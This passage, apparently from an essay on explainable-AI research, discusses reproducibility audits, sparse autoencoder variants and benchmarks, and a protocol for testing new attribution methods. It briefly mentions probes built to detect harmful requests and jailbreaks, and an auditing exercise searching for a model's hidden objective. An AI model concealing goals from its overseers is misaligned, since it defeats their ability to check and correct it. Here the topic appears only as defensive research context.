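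The old method had looked poor partly because authors kept copying its results from earlier papers. Some of those low results seem to come from a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a small fraction of the available image pairs. On photographs of cars, the best newer methods kept a clearer lead, so there had been some progress, though it was small.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural networks for recommending products, films or articles and could reproduce the results of only seven. With carefully chosen settings, simple methods such as recommending what similar users had liked often beat six of the seven. The audit generally ran the neural networks with the settings reported as best in the original papers. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*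 (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

The recommender audit also found that researchers compared new neural networks mainly with other neural networks, including one that simple methods could beat. Each paper could then report an improvement while the whole group still performed worse than older techniques. The same could happen with class activation maps if researchers compare each new version only with Grad-CAM and similar methods.

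Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, create images by training one network to fool another. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of seven versions. They found no evidence that any of them consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper, and concluded that extra computing time and tuning could matter more than a new algorithm.

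That conclusion is stronger than their results support. One newer version, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average score than the original on all four datasets, although the difference on handwritten digits was negligible. On photographs of faces, it scored 41.3, compared with 55.0 for the original (lower is better). Some variants are real improvements, and a fair comparison can find them.

These audits show that unequal tuning and weak comparison methods can create the appearance of progress. They don't prove that the same has happened with attribution methods. The nearest equivalent is Lerma and Lucas's finding that most of the gain from Grad-CAM++ on their test came from discarding negative slopes. An audit of attribution methods would also be harder to interpret, because researchers can check whether a recommender suggested something the user went on to choose, but they disagree about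 what a good deletion score proves.

### The case for tinkering

One of the three objections Moshkovitz and colleagues raise to their own position is that existing methods may be so flawed that building foundations on them would be a waste, and researchers might do better to discard them and try something new. They reply that foundations can be clear goals and tests for future methods, for which they offer a checklist, and needn't be theorems about existing ones.

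Another objection is that quick, informal methods can help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. In the survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. This is some support for the objection, but not strong evidence, because people often feel helped by explanations that don't improve their performance. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that sound principles would eventually save more effort than a series of small adjustments. That may be true, but they offer no evidence for it.

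The most serious objection is that tinkering often comes before theory. Deep learning advanced through designs that worked before anyone could explain why. Lipton and Steinhardt make a similar point about a breakthrough network for ImageNet that combined several techniques before each had been tested separately. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but the results were so good that testing each one first might not have been worth the delay.

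Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, which explanation research lacks. A network that classified more ImageNet photographs correctly was better at the task, whatever its inventors believed about why it worked. Researchers could keep the changes that raised accuracy and drop the rest. Srinivas hopes that explanation research will eventually find a challenge that plays the same role as ImageNet.

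This reply is convincing for general-purpose attribution methods, because tinkering leads to improvement only when people can tell which changes worked. It is weaker for explanations designed for a specific task. For example, Ziegler and colleagues built a tool that reduced the time people needed to find a classifier's mistakes. Researchers could try variations of such a tool and keep whichever saved the most time, without needing a definition of explanation that covers every use.

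Some variety may also be necessary because people want different things from explanations. Freiesleben and König reject the idea that one technique could be best for everyone. Their example is counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different result. Someone who wants to get a loan next time can't act on advice to be younger, but someone challenging the decision as age discrimination needs to know whether a younger applicant would have got the loan.

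Different needs explain some of the variety, such as the difference between marginal and conditional Shapley values, or between Finer-CAM and Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM++ and many variants of Integrated Gradients serve the same users as the methods they modify. If different needs explained most of the variety, users should be able to match a method to their task, yet eight of the 34 people surveyed said they hadn't known which method to choose.

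## Is the same thing happening with sparse autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) describe a model's internal activations instead of scoring its inputs, and most work on them dates from 2023 or later. If small variations are a problem only for heatmaps, research on SAEs should not have the same problem. SAEs are also a more popular topic than attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 31 per cent of the papers they surveyed covered concept-based explanations, a group that includes SAEs.

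### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called its activation. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the model stores each concept as a direction, a particular combination of the numbers. It could then store more concepts than there are numbers in the list, as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

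An SAE tries to find these directions. Its encoder computes a value for each of thousands of candidate features and sets most of them to zero. Its decoder then multiplies each remaining value by that feature's learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the standard version as

$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_Ex+b_E),\qquad \hat x=W_Dh+b_D,\qquad \mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1$$

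Here $x$ is the activation, $h$ holds the feature values and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss $\mathcal L$ penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes many of them to zero. Training needs no labels. People or language models name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it.

### What the variants change

The second term also shrinks values that should stay above zero. Suppose a single feature, whose direction has length 1, should have the value 3. The SAE minimises $(3-h)^2+\lambda h$, and at $\lambda=1$ the value that minimises this is 2.5. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduces the Gated SAE to address problems with this penalty. The Gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active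 and how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first computation. JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of their size, which leaves the value in this example at 3.

Several sparse autoencoder variants differ in which feature values they keep. The table applies four rules to two tokens whose encoder values are (3.0, 2.0, 1.2, −1.0) and (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2).

| Variant | Values it keeps | First token | Second token |
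|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | all positive ones | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 |
| TopK | the largest two for each token | 3.0, 2.0 | 0.9, 0.5 |
| BatchTopK | the largest four in the batch | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2 | 0.9 |
| JumpReLU | those above each feature's own threshold (here 2.5, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.1) | 3.0, 2.0 | 0.5 |

All four rules compare a value with a threshold. BatchTopK gives the same result here as JumpReLU would with a shared threshold of 0.6. But during training, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, while BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features.

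Matryoshka SAEs change the training target to fix a flaw called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can use one fewer active feature by building "mammal" into its "pig" feature. Its "mammal" feature then stops responding to pigs. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activation from only the first part of its feature list, from a longer part, and so on. The first part is too short to include "pig", so its "mammal" feature has to respond to pigs too.

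### Does better reconstruction lead to better results elsewhere?

Karvonen and colleagues list ten SAE variants and write that researchers designed most such improvements to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. But an SAE can do well on that measure without explaining anything. With unlimited features, it could store a separate feature for every activation and reconstruct each one perfectly.

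Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the target predicts anything else by training more than 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models and scoring them on eight metrics. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction when fewer than 100 features were active. Matryoshka came fifth of seven and ReLU came last. Yet Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features. The Matryoshka SAEs also used the BatchTopK rule, so their advantage over plain BatchTopK probably comes from the changed training target.

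*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) then tested the metrics themselves. Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, which measure whether deleting a few features removes one concept and leaves others intact. At some settings, training an SAE lowered both scores, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these two metrics.

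A third win was on sparse probing, which checks how well a single feature predicts a concept. Chanin found that a single run can't distinguish two SAEs unless their scores differ by at least about 0.035, and Karvonen and colleagues had already noted that the scores lie close together. The remaining two results, on absorption and RAVEL, are stronger. Chanin didn't audit absorption. RAVEL tests whether swapping a few feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French, and its overall score barely changed when Chanin reran the test with new random seeds.

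Matryoshka therefore looks like real progress, at least on Gemma-2-2B. It reduces the flaw it was designed to fix and also does better on a separate editing test. The evidence for Grad-CAM++ doesn't show both improvements.

Smaller changes are much harder to judge. Chanin trained four versions of Matryoshka that differed in one setting, using three random seeds for each. The differences between versions were clearly larger than chance on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On nine other metrics, a different version won with each seed. If the four versions were equally good, this would happen 37.5 per cent of the time on any given metric. The rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs but only 0.08 for these similar ones.

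### Simpler methods often do better

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether probes work better when trained on SAE features in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then chose again with SAE probes included. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than with the ordinary methods alone. SAE probes gave no average improvement when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse than logistic regression on data unlike the training set.

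In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the new data. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAEs' reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAEs had discarded relevant information. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

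Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments don't test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalize better to new data. He is right that a poor probe doesn't prove the features wrong, but the results do show that a linear probe is usually the better choice for detecting a known concept. As an exception, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported that classifiers built on SAE features can compete with ordinary ones at detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons, although it still called the ordinary ones a strong baseline.

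SAEs also did poorly at steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, then took the harmonic mean of the three grades. SAEs scored 0.165. Taking the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept, and adding it to the model's activations, scored 0.239. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Wu and colleagues partly blame the SAEs' result on inaccurate feature labels.

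In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested that explanation by matching features to the tags that users gave their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They kept the best matches and tuned the strength of each feature separately. SAEs then scored close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on AxBench, but still below prompting.

Better labels probably did help, because the SAEs nearly matched prompting at including the concept. But the comparison with LoRA is biased towards SAEs, because LoRA's score came from the original AxBench concepts, while the SAEs only had to steer towards tags that already matched a feature. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the original concepts, so the tags may have been easier. The new procedure also needs labelled texts, and not needing them was one of the main attractions of SAEs. With labelled texts, a researcher could calculate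 the difference between averages without training an SAE.

### Do trained features beat random ones?

Scrambling a network's weights showed that some heatmaps didn't depend on what the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control, replacing parts of the SAE with random numbers. One version kept a random decoder fixed during training, and another kept a random encoder fixed. A third could learn, but each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

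| Score on Gemma-2-2B | Fully trained | Kept near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| RAVEL (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |
| Sparse probing (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random versions match trained SAEs, and that good scores therefore can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The third version supports this best, but it is also the least random. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, so it can still learn a lot.

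The two frozen versions are stricter controls, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and on RAVEL. Sparse probing is the weakest of the three scores. A random decoder made no difference to that score, but the test uses only the encoder's output. The random encoder scored 0.65, the same as Karvonen and colleagues got from the model's activations at the same layer without any SAE. Training the encoder therefore added only about 0.05.

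Korznikov and colleagues also ran a known-answer test. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on these activations. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, although it reconstructed about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent.

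A small change to the activation rule can therefore matter a great deal, and measuring reconstruction can miss the difference. The test is less informative about Matryoshka, one of the three that did badly, because the artificial features occurred independently, so there were no pairs like "pig" and "mammal" for it to separate.

### Finding concepts that nobody named

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, and that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody has thought of. In the steering and probing tests, the researcher does already know the concept.

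Smith and colleagues had one such success while sorting harmful requests from harmless ones. They noticed that one of the most useful SAE features responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs.

But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. Marks likewise noted that a simple search through the training data worked well in an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden objective. SAEs can reveal things researchers had missed, but these cases don't show that they do so better than simpler methods.

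Marks expects SAEs to be more useful for removing a known bias when no labelled data isolate it. He and his colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions. Deleting gendered words also worked well, and he accepts that this suggests the task was easier than expected.

### What changed and what stayed the same

SAE research got shared benchmarks and strong comparison methods much sooner than saliency research did. AxBench and SAEBench appeared about two years after SAEs became popular, while LATEC came 11 years after gradient saliency. Some people who developed SAE variants also published evidence against SAEs, including Rajamanoharan, Smith and Conmy, who worked on Gated SAEs before reporting DeepMind's negative results.

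New variants have kept appearing despite the benchmarks. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lets one feature span several directions, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses chunks of text instead of single tokens. Both change what counts as a feature, which is a bigger change than choosing a new threshold.

SAE researchers also improved a convenient score before checking what it predicted. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues warn that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

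Sparse autoencoders also have settings whose right values nobody knows, like LIME's neighbourhood. The most important is the number of features active for each token. Karvonen and colleagues found that having fewer active features often made each one easier to interpret, but increasing the number improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. They suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, though RAVEL scores were better above 400. Nobody knows how many concepts a model uses for each token, so a researcher can justify a number only by how well it works for a given task.

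## What should a paper show before its method counts as new and better?

Researchers call several kinds of contribution "novel", and each kind needs different evidence. For example, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method", and that evaluating existing methods or making them more efficient is equally valuable.

### Four kinds of contribution

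Some methods are designed to answer a new question. Finer-CAM, for example, explains why a network preferred one class to a similar one. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates methods that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. These methods run several versions of a network on the same input, compute attributions for each, and score a feature by how much its attribution varies across versions.

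Suppose two versions of a model compute $3x_1+x_2$ and $3x_1-x_2$, and the input is $(1,1)$. Gradient times input gives $(3,1)$ for the first version and $(3,-1)$ for the second. The first feature contributes most to both outputs, but its attribution has variance 0 across the versions, while the second feature's has variance 1, so the second feature accounts for all the uncertainty. An attribution for the average output, $3x_1$, could not show this. However, new questions like this one rarely have trusted tests. Schiller and colleagues used eight scores and found low agreement between them.

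When a new quantity gives a different number for an old question, the paper has to explain why anyone should prefer that number. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) did this for decision trees, models that sort inputs using a series of yes-or-no questions. An earlier technique, the Saabas method, follows an input down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output after the question about that feature. Suppose a tree gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else, and all four combinations are equally common. The average risk is 20. If the question about fever comes first, the average rises to 40 for patients with a fever, then to 80 for those who also have a cough. Fever therefore gets 20 and the cough gets 40.

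In a second tree, a cough adds another 10 to the risk, and the tree splits on it first. The average prediction rises from 25 to 50 after the cough split and to 90 after the fever split, so the Saabas formula gives cough 25 and fever 40. Cough matters more in this tree than in the first, but its Saabas score falls from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. This small example is better evidence against the Saabas formula than a slightly lower benchmark score would be, because it doesn't depend on a fill value or a dataset.

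The same paper also made a real advance without changing the formula for the scores. Its TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact Shapley values for trees much faster because it doesn't go through every subset of features. For $T$ trees with up to $L$ leaves and depth $D$, and $M$ features, the number of steps falls from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$. With 100 features and a depth of 10, $2^M$ is about $10^{30}$ and $D^2$ is 100. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a model with 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

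Researchers are still reducing the amount of computation required. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) describes PLTreeSHAP, an algorithm that handles the background data that stand in for missing features. With $n$ predictions and $m$ rows of background data, part of the standard calculation takes a number of steps proportional to $mn$. PLTreeSHAP reduces this to a number proportional to $m+n$. If $m$ and $n$ are both 10,000, $m+n$ is 20,000, while $mn$ is 100 million.

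A paper that offers a faster estimate has to show that its method gives the same scores in less time. It doesn't need deletion scores or a study with users. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which presents another fast algorithm, assesses numerical accuracy by checking that the scores add up to the right total. Wrong scores can also add up to the right total, so comparing individual scores with a slow exact calculation on small trees would be a stronger test. QuadraSHAP was 15 to 30 times as fast as the standard SHAP software, but only 2 to 4 times as fast as Linear TreeSHAP, an earlier improvement. The comparison with Linear TreeSHAP better measures what QuadraSHAP adds.

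Speed comparisons also have to be between methods that compute the same quantity. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes the two common versions of SHAP for trees, which treat missing features differently, so switching between them changes the scores as well as the speed.

New evidence about an old method is also a contribution. Two papers that provide such evidence, by Adebayo and colleagues on guided backpropagation and by Lerma and Lucas on Grad-CAM++, are more useful than many that propose another formula.

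### Ten steps for testing a new method

A paper that proposes a new quantity and claims it is better has the most to prove. The table lists the steps in order, with the error each can catch.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question, and a result that would refute the claim | a claim that no result could contradict |
| 2. Write the method as a set of design choices and name its nearest relative | an old formula in new notation |
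| 3. Compare its maps with the relative's, and measure how much the relative's maps vary with its own settings | a difference no larger than an ordinary change of settings |
| 4. Remove the new components one at a time | credit for a complicated part when a simple one produced the gain |
| 5. Tune all the methods equally | a gain that comes from extra effort on the settings |
| 6. Include trivial comparison methods | a score that a useless map can win |
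| 7. Fix several scores and fill values in advance | a test chosen because the new method wins it |
| 8. Run known-answer tests | convincing maps that are wrong, and software bugs |
| 9. Test a task that people need explanations for | a higher score that helps nobody |
| 10. Report uncertainty over models as well as images | a gain that exists on one or two networks |

### Finding the nearest relative

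Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend that every explanation paper make claims that an experiment could refute. "Our maps are more interpretable" is too vague to test. A paper on a new class activation map could claim that blurring the 10 per cent of pixels the map ranks highest will lower the class score more than blurring Grad-CAM's top 10 per cent, on at least four of five networks. Sarpong and Commey add that a paper claiming general superiority should identify which failure the method fixes and what drawbacks the fix has. SmoothGrad, for example, reduces noise but describes a wider neighbourhood of the input.

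Writing out the design choices shows which existing method differs least from the new one. The two methods may still give identical scores on some networks, as several class activation maps do on the last layer of a ResNet, so the team should test them on networks where their scores can differ. When the scores do differ, the team can use Sarpong and Commey's procedure for investigating disagreements. They first check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. They then compare the reference inputs and the treatment of missing features, and check each method's approximation error against a run with more samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks comes from the formulas.

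The size of that difference means little on its own, but it can be compared with how much the older method's maps change when its settings change. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, changed one setting at a time in several attribution methods and measured how much the maps changed on 1,735 photographs. LIME's maps often changed when only the random seed changed. Occlusion was more sensitive to patch width, which ranged from 5 to 53 pixels, than SmoothGrad was to the number of samples.

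Averages over a dataset can hide changes in the maps for individual photographs. A new random seed could visibly change LIME's map for a single photograph, but the average insertion score varied only about 1/130 as much when Bansal and colleagues changed the seed as when they changed the number of patches. A paper must therefore compare, photograph by photograph, its new method with the older method it resembles.

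Smoothing can also make maps look alike for reasons unrelated to the formulas. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of samples, SmoothGrad's maps for one network became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of a different network. A team should therefore include a control, such as the correlation between maps from two unrelated methods, to estimate how much similarity comes from smoothness alone.

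### Giving every method the same chance

Lerma and Lucas removed components one at a time and found that a single ReLU produced most of the gain from Grad-CAM++. But removing one component at a time has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two components is enough to produce the gain, removing just one changes nothing, as with the dog's two ears. Testing each component alone as well would reveal this.

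Tuning a new method more than the old one can make it look better even when it isn't. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary randomly between settings with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a team reports the best of 20 settings for the new method but runs the old method only once, the new method will score about 0.019 higher on average.

Default settings can put the old method at a further disadvantage. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), which covers methods that rate training examples, found that changing one setting from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled a method's score. The best settings also differed between datasets and models, so a default that worked well in the original paper may do badly elsewhere.

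*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) is too pessimistic in arguing that explanations cannot be tuned automatically because no single score measures their overall quality. A team can tune every method on one score, with the same number of attempts for each so that none benefits from extra tuning, and then compare them on other scores. The ranking would still depend on which score the team used for tuning.

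Ideally, researchers tune and test methods on separate images, but a small team may not have enough for both. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tuned models on their test data. When they did this for every model, the rankings hardly changed, and in many cases they selected exactly the same model as when tuning on separate data. The scores were still too optimistic. Their tasks also had correct labels, which attribution lacks, so the finding may not fully apply to attribution. It does suggest that reusing images distorts a ranking less if every method benefits equally.

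Trivial comparison methods such as random scores, an edge detector and Fake-CAM are easy to add because they need little or no computation. If one of them beats serious methods on a metric, as Fake-CAM did on Average Drop, the team should distrust that metric.

### Choosing the tests before seeing the results

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how a researcher could make a chosen method win. They scored three methods on handwritten digits with a deletion-style test, using two common fills for the deleted pixels. Lower scores are better, and the last column averages each method's two ranks.

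| Method | Noise fill | Blur fill | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 | 1.5 |
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** | 2 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 | 2.5 |

LRP moved from last to first when the fill changed. The test has other settings, including how many pixels to replace at each step, how to turn the resulting curve into one number, and how to rescale the attributions. If each of these four settings had three reasonable options, a researcher could choose from 81 versions of the test.

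Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods across many settings instead of relying on one. This makes the results harder to manipulate, but an average can hide that tests with different fills measure different things. A team should choose fills that suit its question and report the result for each.

A team that lists its scores, fills and images in a dated public file before the first run can't choose them afterwards. The file should include any threshold, since changing the threshold alone changed the ranking in Aksoy's comparison. It should also name more than one score, because Klein and colleagues found that a method can rank first on one faithfulness score and near the bottom on others.

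Known-answer tests are still necessary because a score fixed in advance may still be a poor one. The most convincing ones have answers that don't depend on how researchers define importance, such as a test with an input that the model never uses. If the paper also claims that the maps help people, it needs a test in which separate groups do the relevant task with the maps, with a simpler aid, and with no aid.

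### Counting networks as well as images

Papers that introduced well-known attribution methods often tested few networks. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) lists earlier papers, including five from 2014 to 2017 that tested one to three networks each. Testing more images doesn't make up for testing few networks, because the results still only show how the method behaves on those networks.

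An experiment on chest X-rays illustrates the difference. Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks in two phases and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped between the phases (*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*). An overlap of 1 means the region did not change.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 | 0.134 |
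| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** | 0.009 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.136 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with one attribution method and DenseNet201 with the other. Elangovan and Ting call this a reversal of the ranking, although ResNet50V2 came last both times. They conclude that researchers shouldn't call a network's explanations stable after testing only one method.

The same numbers can show whether LayerCAM's maps are generally more stable than those of Grad-CAM++. If $\bar g$ is the average difference over $n$ networks and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, the usual test statistic is

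$$t=\frac{\bar g}{s/\sqrt n}$$

Here $\bar g$ is 0.093 and the standard error $s/\sqrt n$ is 0.042, so $t$ is about 2.2. With three networks, $t$ would have to exceed 4.3 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The study used 2,430 images, which is enough to measure each network's averages precisely. But three networks are too few to show that LayerCAM would also be more stable on others. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes the three are a random sample of the networks people use.

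### An invented example

In this invented example, a team changes how Grad-CAM computes its weights and reports that the new maps are sharper and score higher on the insertion metric.

The new maps have an average correlation of 0.94 with the Grad-CAM maps of the same photographs. The team then computes Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer and from the one before it, and these have a correlation of 0.81. The new formula therefore changes the maps less than moving Grad-CAM back one layer does. A small change can still matter, as Finer-CAM's does, but the team would have to say where the maps differ and why the difference is useful.

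The gains in insertion score on five networks are 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0.01. Their average is 0.006 and their standard deviation is 0.0114, so

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt n}=\frac{0.0114}{\sqrt5}\approx0.005,\qquad t\approx\frac{0.006}{0.005}\approx1.2$$

With five networks, $t$ would have to exceed 2.8 for the gain to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.008 to 0.020, so the results neither show a gain nor rule one out. If the true average gain were 0.006, the team would need about 30 networks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

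The same results could look decisive if the team counted images instead of networks. With 2,000 images per network and a standard deviation of 0.1 between images, treating all 10,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.001 and a $t$ of 6. That would be good evidence of an average gain on these five networks, but it would not show what to expect on other networks.

The team could still publish the formula as a variant of Grad-CAM that produces similar maps and has no demonstrated advantage. If the new weights took less time to compute, that would be a better claim to test.

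### What existing checklists leave out

Moshkovitz and colleagues end their position paper with a five-point checklist. An explanation paper should define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that matches the goal, describe a concrete use, and evaluate the method with people in that setting. Counterfactual explanations, for example, have the precise goal of finding the smallest feasible change that alters the prediction. They criticize the goal of extracting "human-understandable concepts" when a paper doesn't define a concept. They accept that no single paper may satisfy all five points, but argue that earlier work has achieved each one separately.

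Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist is for any study that uses attributions, including applied work. The first five items specify the calculation: the model and output, the features and how the map displays them, the reference input, the treatment of missing features, and the path or sampling scheme. The other five cover the axioms the method satisfies, the approximation error, the result of a randomisation test, one score each for faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

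They give two short sample reports. One uses TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows to explain a credit-risk model and states that there is no sampling error. The calculation is exact for those rows, but a different 1,000 rows would give slightly different scores. The other covers all ten checklist items and reports an insertion score of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients. Readers can't tell whether 0.74 is good, because the checklist doesn't require a comparison with another method.

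In *Saliency Cards* (2023), Boggust, Suresh and colleagues designed a standard summary to help users choose between methods. They reviewed 25 method papers and 33 evaluations and identified ten attributes. Five describe how the method works, including whether repeated runs give the same map and how much the map depends on the settings. Three describe whether the map responds to changes in the input, the class and the model, and two describe how people perceive the map.

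They also interviewed nine people about the cards. The eight who had used saliency methods had all chosen them partly because they were popular, and their needs conflicted. A computational biologist wanted maps that highlighted few features, so that colleagues could check them, while a developer of saliency methods wanted to see every feature that affected the prediction. A new method can therefore be useful by meeting a need that existing methods don't, and comparing cards can reveal such needs. But the cards aren't designed to show that two methods are the same calculation. LRP and gradient times input could have separate cards even though they give identical scores on some networks.

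Together, the three proposals cover the question, the design choices, faithfulness and the task, and partly cover known-answer tests. Sarpong and Commey also tell authors to cite known equivalences, which would help identify a method's nearest relative. None of the three requires a team to check whether its maps differ from the relative's by more than the relative's own maps vary. Nor do they require a team to remove components, tune methods equally, include trivial comparison methods, fix the tests in advance or report uncertainty across models. A paper could therefore satisfy all three proposals and still present an ordinary change of settings as a better method. Sarpong and Commey wrote their list for reporting, and Boggust and colleagues wrote theirs for choosing a method, so neither list needed the missing steps.

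### Cost and early ideas

Most of the ten steps take little computing time, so a small team can do them. Suppose the team tests ten maps: the new method, a version without its main component, five settings of the nearest relative, the plain gradient, an edge detector and Fake-CAM. With 500 images, five pretrained networks, two scores, two fills and 20 points on each curve, this takes 2 million network runs. At 1,000 images a second, the tests take about 33 minutes. Methods like Score-CAM, which need hundreds of runs for every map, would take longer.

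A minimum version could consist of those tests, fixed in advance, plus a claim that could fail, the new formula next to that of its nearest relative, a weight-randomisation test and one planted feature. Without a user study, the team should not claim that the maps help people. User studies are the expensive part, because detecting a small difference takes many participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, an automatic score already validated against people's performance on the same task. That would help, but the location and deletion scores that researchers have compared with people's performance predicted it poorly.

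A strict protocol could also discourage ideas whose benefits nobody can measure yet. NeurIPS has a separate category, "Concept & Feasibility", for highly original ideas that are too broad to validate in one paper. One of its two examples is the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new network design that had shown promise only on tasks based on handwritten digits. The claims in such a paper still need strong support. A new question about explanations could qualify, but another set of weights for Grad-CAM wouldn't be original enough. A team with a modest early idea can still publish its formula, name the most similar existing method, and wait for evidence before claiming an improvement.

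Negative findings are harder to publish. NeurIPS has a category for them, but only for surprising results on important questions, and few readers would be surprised that a variant of Grad-CAM failed to beat Grad-CAM. A team with that result has a reason to leave it unpublished or to look for a metric on which the variant wins. Reviewers could make both less likely by accepting careful comparisons as ordinary papers, which the general NeurIPS guidelines already allow.
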